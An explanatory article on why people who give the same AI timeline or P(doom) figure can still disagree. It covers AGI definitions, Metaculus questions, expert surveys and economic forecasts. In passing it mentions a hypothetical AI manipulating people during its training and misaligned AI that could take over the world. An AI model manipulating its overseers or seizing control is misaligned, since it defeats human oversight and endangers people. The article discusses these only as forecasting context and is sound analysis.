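# AI timelines and P(doom): how people can share a figure and still disagree

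## What are AI timelines and P(doom), and how can two people share a figure and disagree?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI as capable as people across most cognitive work. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will lead to a catastrophe, most often human extinction, though many people also count a permanent loss of human control over the future. People tend to give a timeline as a year ("AGI by 2032") and a P(doom) as a percentage ("20%").

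The two figures estimate different things. One person can expect AGI in five years and think it will go well, while another expects it in fifty and thinks it will probably kill everyone. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has written a book on the problem of controlling AI, also separates the two. He says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

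People use both figures as shorthand. In the San Francisco Bay Area, "What are your timelines?" or "What's your P(doom)?" can start a dinner party conversation, and some people quote a number mainly to show that they take the risk seriously. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to P(doom), the funder Open Philanthropy also used such subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare.

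### Where "P(doom)" came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong by Tim Tyler, a programmer who was sceptical of predictions of doom. He wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated". He was writing about the end of the world in general, and his examples were the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*. He suspected that people who predict doom like the attention, or like the idea of saving everyone. In 2010 he used the term again, this time about AI, to argue that an organisation raising money to save the world has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

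Nobody seems to have found a use of "p(doom)" between then and 6 November 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in an online chat with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The log appears in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). They were discussing a scenario in which an AI system starts to manipulate people during its training. Shah remarked that whether the programmers would worry at this warning sign was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", a crux being a question whose answer would change a person's view. Shah did not explain the term and Yudkowsky did not ask, which suggests that it was already in private use. They did not need to define doom either, because Shah had written "existential catastrophe" one sentence earlier, meaning extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

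The figure lost that kind of context in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March, well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public, and journalists started collecting people's figures. The Cosmos Institute lists 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, 10–20% for Hinton and 95–100% for Yudkowsky, with a mean of about 14% among AI researchers who answered a survey. The figures on such lists answer different questions, though listing them together makes them look comparable. Some people meant the next decade, others meant the whole century, and some gave a figure that holds only if someone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain.

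### What a complete forecast contains

A P(doom) is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief stated as a probability. A credence differs from a frequency, which anyone can count. In 1662 John Graunt used London parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone who doubted him could check the same records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. A bet shows roughly what a credence means. If your credence in rain tomorrow is 30%, you should be roughly indifferent between three dollars now and a promise of ten dollars if it rains.

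A person's credences have to fit together as a probability distribution, which divides 100 points among all the ways the future could go, with no overlaps. For a timeline, the possibilities are dates, plus "never". Suppose someone puts 10 points on AGI before 2030, 40 on 2030 to 2032, 30 on 2033 to 2050, and 20 on later or never. Their median, the date by which half the points have fallen, is the end of 2032. Someone with 45 points before 2030 and 5 on 2030 to 2032 has the same median, but should be far more surprised to reach 2030 without AGI.

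Then there is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another happens. A reader commenting on Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the figure into P(AGI) and P(doom | AGI), where the upright bar means "given". If doom from AI can come only through AGI, the pieces multiply:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

Two people can both put P(doom) at 20% and still disagree about AGI. One might think AGI has a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does. The other might put those chances at 80% and 25%. The first person doubts that AGI will be built this century but thinks disaster is as likely as not if it is. The second thinks AGI will probably arrive and will probably be fine.

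A forecast that another person can compare with their own therefore needs five parts, and the usual short forms leave most of them out.

| Part | What it settles | In "AGI by 2032" | In "my P(doom) is 20%" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | What has to happen | AGI, which has no agreed threshold | Doom, which may or may not include survival without control |
| Horizon | By when | 2032, though perhaps its start and perhaps its end | Unstated: ten years, this century, ever |
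| Condition | What the speaker takes for granted | Perhaps no major war and no ban | Perhaps that someone builds AGI |
| Kind of credence | Whether the figure comes from the speaker's own model alone, or also allows for error and other people's opinions | Unstated | Unstated |
| Summary | Which number the speaker picks out of a wider belief | The median, the likeliest single year, or a year by which they feel nearly sure | A total over all the bad outcomes, or the middle of a range |

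A fully specified P(doom), which people rarely give in casual conversation, might be: "Based on my own model, ignoring other people's views, I put a total probability of 20% on AI causing human extinction by the end of 2100, given that someone builds AGI by 2050."

### One figure, many futures

The arithmetic shows why a shared figure settles so little. Call each possible future w, and write p(w) for the credence a person gives it. Let D be the set of futures which that person counts as doom within the horizon. Then

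P(doom) = the sum of p(w) over every w in D

Two people can reach the same sum with different sets D, or agree on D and spread their points differently within it. Nobody can therefore work out the entries from the sum alone.

Maya and Jonas are invented forecasters. Both put P(doom) by 2100 at 20%, and both count extinction and a permanent loss of human control as doom.

| Future, up to 2100 | Maya | Jonas |
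| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction before 2040 | 18 | 0.5 |
| AI causes human extinction in 2040 or later | 1 | 0.5 |
| People survive but slowly lose control of their future, after 2040 | 1 | 19 |
| None of these | 80 | 80 |

Maya fears something that could kill her within fifteen years. Jonas expects to survive the outcome he fears, and might have trouble saying which year it happened. If 2040 arrives with everybody alive and people still in charge, and neither has learned anything else, each strikes out the first row and scales the rest back up to 100. Maya's P(doom) falls to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%, while Jonas's is 19.5 in 99.5, still almost 20%. Their figures were the same for years and now differ by a factor of eight, although neither has changed their mind about how AI works.

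This is false agreement, in which two people give the same figure but expect different things. The opposite, false disagreement, occurs when people who expect much the same thing give different figures. For example, a third forecaster, Lena, might have exactly the same distribution as Jonas but use "doom" only for extinction, so she says 1%. She looks more optimistic than Jonas on a list of P(doom)s, but they assign the same probability to every outcome. False disagreement can also arise when one person gives a conditional probability and the other doesn't. If two people both put AGI at 40% and disaster given AGI at 50%, one may quote the 50% and the other the 20%. With timelines, the difference often comes from the choice of milestone. A person who says 2030 for AI that can do most office work and a person who says 2040 for AI that has remade the economy may expect the same course of events.

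Two people really disagree if they give different numbers for the same event, horizon, condition and kind of credence. Maya and Jonas disagree in this sense about extinction before 2040. She gives it 18% and he gives it 0.5%, so her estimate is 36 times his, even though their totals match.

### Intelligence estimates and rain

People had this problem with words long before AI. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year, and called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted his questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower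 odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. He wondered whether they had spent five months "seeming to agree" on estimates without really agreeing.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied words to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12; and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other expressions, which suggests why such a chart was useful.

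Kent failed to move analysts from words to numbers, though people often credit him with doing so. Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom he called the "poets", said he was giving language a bogus precision. The CIA concedes in its introduction to his essay that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". Decades later, the National Intelligence Council, the successor to his old office, added a key to its reports that gave percentage ranges for words like "probably".

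Kent's chart specifies only how likely an event is. That was enough for him because his estimates already named the event and the date, such as an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951. P(doom) has the opposite problem, because it gives a number but leaves listeners to guess the event and the date.

Weather forecasts show how badly such guesses can go. Americans have heard percentage chances of rain in their forecasts since 1965. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people what the forecast in the title meant. They surveyed people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in the autumn of 2002. Each person chose the most and the least fitting of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, which is the only reading under which there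 might be no rain at all tomorrow.

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers got it right. In the four European cities, between one-fifth and one-third did. People there most often chose "30% of the time" as the best of the three readings and the correct one as the worst. "A percentage of days is most absurd," said one person in Milan. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (Research in Germany, 2020) reports a later survey in which only one-fifth of respondents knew what a 30% chance of rain in Berlin means.

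Frequent exposure to percentage forecasts did not help much. Dutch forecasters had used percentages since 1975, yet the Dutch did no better than people with far less exposure. Among individuals, the share of life spent with such forecasts had a correlation of only 0.2 with choosing the right answer. This gives little reason to hope that people will agree on what P(doom) means just by repeating it.

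The study's result seems to depend on how researchers word the three readings, which were terse. When the meteorologist Allan Murphy and colleagues tried longer options on 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, in 1980, only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" one. Most of the 79 still misread the forecast, taking it to mean rain *somewhere* in the area rather than at a given spot. The misreading may also matter little for rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what probability people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand, and the averages ranged only from 50.6% to 55.9% across the three readings.

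Both teams found that most people correctly understood the "30%" as 3 in 10, or as odds of 7 to 3 against. Murphy's team concluded that people misunderstood the event being forecast. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought the confusion was about the reference class, the set of similar cases over which a forecaster counts. They wanted forecasters to explain that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction. Forecasters can't do the same for AI because there is no run of comparable cases to count. As the Cosmos Institute points out, someone who classes extinction by AI as "new technology going wrong" will arrive at a different probability from someone who classes it as "species-level catastrophe". But a person who says 20% can still specify which event they mean and by what date.

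## When someone gives a date for AI, what is supposed to happen by then?

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, lists predictions for the next twelve months. Most describe something a reader could check, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. One is just "AGI 2027". The editors grade their predictions each year, but it is hard to see how they will grade this one, because AGI had already arrived in February 2026 by one published definition and will probably take more than twenty years by another.

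### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could talk well about anything but couldn't do most jobs would fall short. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" work includes manual work, or whether the systems must actually do the work or only be capable of it. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test, under which AGI exists once OpenAI has systems that can earn $100 billion in profit, so a very good advertising system might qualify.

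*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed grades instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The researchers rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging. The ratings exclude physical tasks. They also don't depend on whether a system has been deployed, because laws and public attitudes can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to the technology. Anyone who uses this scale to give a date also has to name a level.

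In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measurable standard for AGI, which is to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten abilities, taken from a theory psychologists use in human intelligence testing, and made each worth ten points out of a hundred. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57, with almost no points for storing long-term memories. A system could score 100 before anyone knows whether it can do a particular job.

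*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The spring 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they perform. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour and still qualify. At that price many employers would presumably keep their staff, so AGI in this sense could exist for a while without replacing many people. A footnote instead describes AI outperforming "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That compares AI with better people on what may be fewer tasks, and it sets no limit on cost.

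### Milestones other than AGI

Some forecasters avoid the term. One alternative is to ask when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, a question that several well-known forecasters answered in 2023. This milestone doesn't require robots, and the word "could" means that it can be met without anyone losing their job. The last few percent are the difficult part, because some remote jobs may stay human if the law requires a responsible person to sign or clients like dealing with a person. A forecaster who worries about those jobs will give a later date than one who doesn't, even if both expect AI to be equally capable.

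Other forecasters care most about AI research, since AI that improves AI could speed up everything after it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts with a milestone called Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company does not need to lay anyone off. Because the milestone depends on what its managers would choose, outsiders might not know when it had been reached.

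An AI company could automate its coding and still need people for other parts of its research. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that as AI does more of the coding at AI companies, coding takes up less of the working day. The remaining work includes long, messy tasks on which he thinks AI could lag by many years. He also passes on a rule of thumb from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. When AI succeeds about half the time on a set of tasks, it always succeeds at roughly a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. A company can let the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but it still needs people for the ones where AI always fails.

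The AI Futures Project's next milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The group means TED-AI when it plots its forecasts for "AGI". Superintelligence is more capable still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", but people can disagree about how large a gap counts as "greatly".

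Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition depends on a system's effects rather than its abilities, so a narrow system that changed the economy that much would count, while a highly capable system that nobody used would not.

Surveys of AI researchers often use yet another milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" brings in plumbing and surgery, and "more cheaply" is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's allowance of five times the cost. (The researchers gave far later dates when the same survey asked about every occupation.)

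| Milestone | Physical work | Cost | Release or use | Effect on the world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Unclear | No limit | Unclear | None required |
| "Expert" AGI on DeepMind's scale | Not needed | No limit | Not needed | None required |
| AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | Not needed | At most five times human labour | On sale | None required |
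| AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs | Not needed | Not stated | Not needed | None required |
| Automated Coder | Not needed | Low enough for one company to prefer it to its engineers | In use inside that company | None required |
| High-level machine intelligence | Needed | Lower than human labour | Not needed | None required |
| Transformative AI | Not needed as such | No limit | Needed in practice | On the scale of the Industrial Revolution |

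### The two Metaculus questions

Many people who quote a date for AGI take it from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Metaculus has two AGI questions, each with more than 1,700 forecasters, and people often cite a date without saying which question it came from.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests:

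- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of an old chatbot contest called the Loebner Prize
- score 90% on sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from pictures of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams
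- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The tasks should all be easy for a typical college-educated person. The rules, which Andy Matuschak copied into his notes, require a single system to do all of them and to be unified enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an SAT problem.

The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may send text, images and audio and are told to ask difficult questions. The system must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average 90% on a broad exam covering dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems on the first attempt. Each task only has to be one that "at least some humans" can do, so no single person has to be able to do them all.

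Each question resolves when someone demonstrates the system, when its developers credibly state that it qualifies, or, if people disagree, when the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. Metaculus (2023) then uses the date on which somebody first described the system in public, even if the judgement comes later, so the first weakly general AI could in principle already exist but not yet have been voted on.

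In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. In October 2025, the medians had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033. The gap between them shrank from over five and a half years to a little over three, almost entirely because the median for general AI moved earlier.

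The forecast for the easier question has barely moved lately. Its median was 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and then January 2026 by the time The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That date passed without such a system. Later that year, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Yet forecasters still put a system that passes a chatbot test, a school exam and a test on a 1984 video game about a year away. The most likely explanation is the question's detailed requirements. No developer has much reason to train a leading model on fewer than ten SAT exams or to enter it in a defunct contest, so the forecast partly depends on whether anyone will try to meet them.

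*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the AI-focused careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the harder question is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict for someone interested in remote work or science, because robots lag behind software and the model car requirement could delay the date. It is too lax because it doesn't test whether an AI can work independently over a long period or have a new scientific idea. An AI could meet its criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

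Another question on the site shows how badly the milestones fit together. Forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for "general AI". Medians don't strictly add this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so they may be a group that expects faster progress. Still, the order makes some sense if many forecasters think the model car task is harder for AI than outthinking humanity.

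### One forecaster, several dates

Asking the same forecasters about different milestones shows how much of a gap in dates comes from the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. For AGI, the median expert said 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100. Superforecasters said 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI. The same people in the same weeks gave dates about twenty years apart, and a journalist could quote either as the panel's "AI timeline".

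The choice of definition makes much less difference to the dates given by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. By August, when the group published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their forecasts had shortened slightly again, and Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was before the spring of 2029. In an earlier comparison, the group's model with Kokotajlo's settings put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, one year after Automated Coder, a shorter gap than the one between Metaculus's dates for its two versions of AGI.

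That one-year gap depends heavily on how quickly AI improves at "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Replacing Kokotajlo's value for that rate with Lifland's, with nothing else changed, lengthened the gap to 1.75 years. Which of two people has the earlier forecast can also depend on the milestone. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected Automated Coder a little earlier than Lifland did and TED-AI a little later. Either of them could therefore have the earlier date for "AGI", depending on which milestone they meant by it.

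The method behind the August forecast makes it possible to see how a threshold turns into a date. In its simplest version, the AI Futures Project estimates how many times faster AI makes the programmers at leading companies, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

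log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028. The group's full model puts Automated Coder at a speed-up of 32, which would take about 25 months, until September 2028. Raising the required speed-up by more than half therefore delays the date by less than four months. With a doubling time of ten months, the same change would delay it by about seven. A higher requirement adds more time when progress is slower, which is why a change in definition that hardly affects Kokotajlo's date can move the expert panel's by decades.

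Some forecasters disagree about the speed of progress even when they use the same definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland are about two years apart on Automated Coder, a milestone they defined together. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces forecasts from 2023 in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all answered the question about 99% of remote jobs and gave very different medians.

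The dates people usually compare involve both kinds of difference. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. Erdil said 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Amodei and Patel could both be right, since a system might be smarter than nearly everyone and still not retain what it learns on the job. Amodei and Erdil are harder to reconcile, because it is unclear why AI that outperforms almost everyone at almost everything would need another eighteen years to take over remote jobs.

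### Here already, or around 2050

The widest gap in 2026 was between a claim that AGI already exists and a forecast that puts it near the middle of the century. The claim comes from *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature by four academics from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to the excerpts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that generally intelligent artificial systems exist "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring human ways of thinking. A summary on the blog Science And Sciencibility (2026) gives the standard as the ability to convincingly imitate a person's "broad, flexible cognitive competence". As evidence, they cite language models' ability to hold a conversation, write passable prose and poetry, solve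 mathematical problems, propose experiments and help write code. Their approach follows Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in a text conversation.

The comparison is therefore with an ordinary person, over the length of a conversation or a set task. A system doesn't have to be cheap, work unsupervised for a month or outperform a good accountant. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten accountants and nine out of ten people in every other desk job, so falling short in one occupation is enough to delay the date. The Nature piece and the panel need not contradict each other, because someone could accept that AI has the general competence of an educated person today and also expect it to take until 2050 to outperform nine out of ten professionals in the last remaining field.

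Some people reject even the weaker claim. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that much of the case rests on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions. He argues that even many good scores don't establish generality, because a general system must also cope with things the benchmarks don't test. He also complains that people have redefined AGI, first as the ability to do a large share of paid work and lately as high benchmark scores. The two sides would still disagree if they shared a definition, because they differ over what would count as evidence that a system is general.

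As for the panel's figure, "2050" leaves out a condition. The institute first asked for the probability of AGI before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year *if* that happens. The answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To drop the condition, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The panel's unconditional 50% point therefore falls around 2057. This is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

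The event itself is also slightly odd, because the institute asked when more than half of its own panellists would *agree* that AGI exists. An expert who expected AGI in 2040, but thought colleagues would argue about it for five years, should have answered 2045. The panel's organisers had a similar problem with an earlier question. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe progress as "rapid", and that this is different from the probability of rapid progress.

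The panel's dates may be too late. Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and METR measured 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The misses were much larger in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

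However, not all of that applies to AGI, because AI improves fastest on clean problems in mathematics and coding, while the panel's date depends on the occupation where it improves slowest.

### Hikers in a cloud

Ord thinks "AGI" is a useful term even if AGI can be here already and also thirty years off. He compares AI forecasters to hikers in a valley, looking up at a mountain that rises through the clouds. The hikers can talk meaningfully about being inside the cloud and then above it, and they pack ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, and nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. But they were certainly inside it at some point, and the ropes were still a good idea. Ord thinks of AGI as the cloud and superintelligence as the clear air above it. He sets the bar for AGI a bit higher than the Nature article does, but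 concedes that it is "already debatable" whether we have reached it.

Arguments about definitions have grown heated because the forecast dates are now much closer. In 2020 the Metaculus median for general AI was about fifty years away, so it mattered little if a vague definition shifted the date by a few years. With the median four years away, that shift can be as long as the time remaining. Vague terms were adequate for deciding whether to prepare at all, but they are a poor basis for comparing a forecast of 2028 with one of 2031.

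AI's abilities improve at different speeds. It was solving open problems in mathematics while forecasters were still waiting for it to build a model car. Two people watching the same systems can therefore disagree about which threshold comes first, as well as about when the systems crossed it.

Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, because he wants to know the date by which plans need to have produced results. He loosely describes it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with goals that conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, with a very wide range around it.

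Any such milestone depends on the world as well as on the AI. Suppose that the best system of 2030 would take ten years to remake the economy, and that the best system of 2031 would take one. The 2031 system transforms the economy by 2032, but the 2030 system would have done so by 2040, so it is unclear which was the first transformative AI. A ban, a war or a shortage of electricity could also postpone the date without making any system less capable. Even whether an AI "could take over the world" depends partly on how well the world defends itself.

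This dependence is mostly an advantage for Ord's purpose. Someone planning a career or a law needs to know when the world will change, and a date for a benchmark would leave them to guess how long afterward that will happen. But the dependence makes forecasts harder to compare. Two people can agree about every system that companies will build and still give different years because one of them expects strict regulation. The AI Futures Project had this problem among its own members. Its published materials implied that the forecasts allowed for political slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Since August 2026, the project has based all its dates on the assumption that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasters can also give one date for the system and another for its effects.

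## What does each forecaster expect to follow once the date arrives?

Two people who both expect AI that can do most office work by 2032 may still disagree widely about 2040. One thinks companies will adopt it about as slowly as they adopted computers. The other thinks the AI will design its own successors and the economy will be several times larger within a few years.

Economists' published forecasts differ this much. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lined up fourteen of them. At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI will add at most about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. At the high end, Anton Korinek and his co-author Suh describe a scenario in which the economy grows by 18% a year, and a model from the research group Epoch AI gives 30%. (Ege Erdil, who led the work on that model, says he doesn't personally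 expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.)

Much of this range comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu assumes AI can help with 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and that within ten years firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks, with average labour cost savings of 27%. Korinek and Suh assume machines can do every task within twenty years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* starts its explanation of the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek with which jobs AI can automate. Cunningham also concluded that the disagreement is about AI rather than economics.

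In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) concluded from a survey that experts disagree mainly about the economics. This suggests that people with the same timeline can still disagree about what follows.

### From a capable system to a changed economy

An AI system has little effect until people use it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In his slides, he argues that there are limits on how fast new methods can be invented, turned into products and adopted. He cites estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He calculates that this use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies about 25% more output in each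 assisted hour. Factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity, and he expects companies that adopt AI to have to do the same. He also thinks that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption would hold back the technology as well as its effects.

Bottlenecks can limit the gains even where everybody uses AI. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly, while people take as long as before to do the rest. The project goes ten times faster, and making the AI better at that 90% won't speed it up further. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the first 90% of tasks and still expect very different economies, if only one of them thinks AI will soon do the last 10% too.

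AI research could avoid the delays of slow adoption, since the companies that build AI are also its first users. If AI speeds up that research, each improvement helps to produce the next. Forecasters call the move from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it would take months or decades. Suppose two forecasters give the same date for the first doubling in the quality of AI software, and both expect that doubling to take a year. If one expects every later doubling to take 30% less time than the one before, five doublings would take about 33 months. If the other expects each doubling to take 20% longer than the last, because good ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for chips, the same five would take nearly seven and a half years.

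Faster research also affects whether AI gives the economy a single lift or a higher rate of growth. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, whose estimate is among the fourteen, suppose that AI makes people who work with their minds 30% more productive, and that such work makes up 60% of the economy:

0.30 × 0.60 = 18% more output

Without AI, growth of 1.5% a year would make output about 35% larger after twenty years. The lift raises that to about 59%. If AI also adds one percentage point to growth every year by speeding up innovation, output is about 93% larger. Karger and colleagues also describe models in which AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. They cite a review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

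### The 2026 economic forecasting study

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, which may be why only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Only two of the 69 economists came from the study's list of well-known economists.

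Everyone read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and help laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
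- In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance programmer, compresses years of research into months or days, and manages a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, while robots fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

A capability counted only if a system could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but the system didn't have to be in use. For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose it most often as the best match. They then forecast the economy both overall and assuming that a given scenario had come true.

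| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI | Growth a year, 2045–49: overall | The same, if AI is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050: overall | The same, if AI is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

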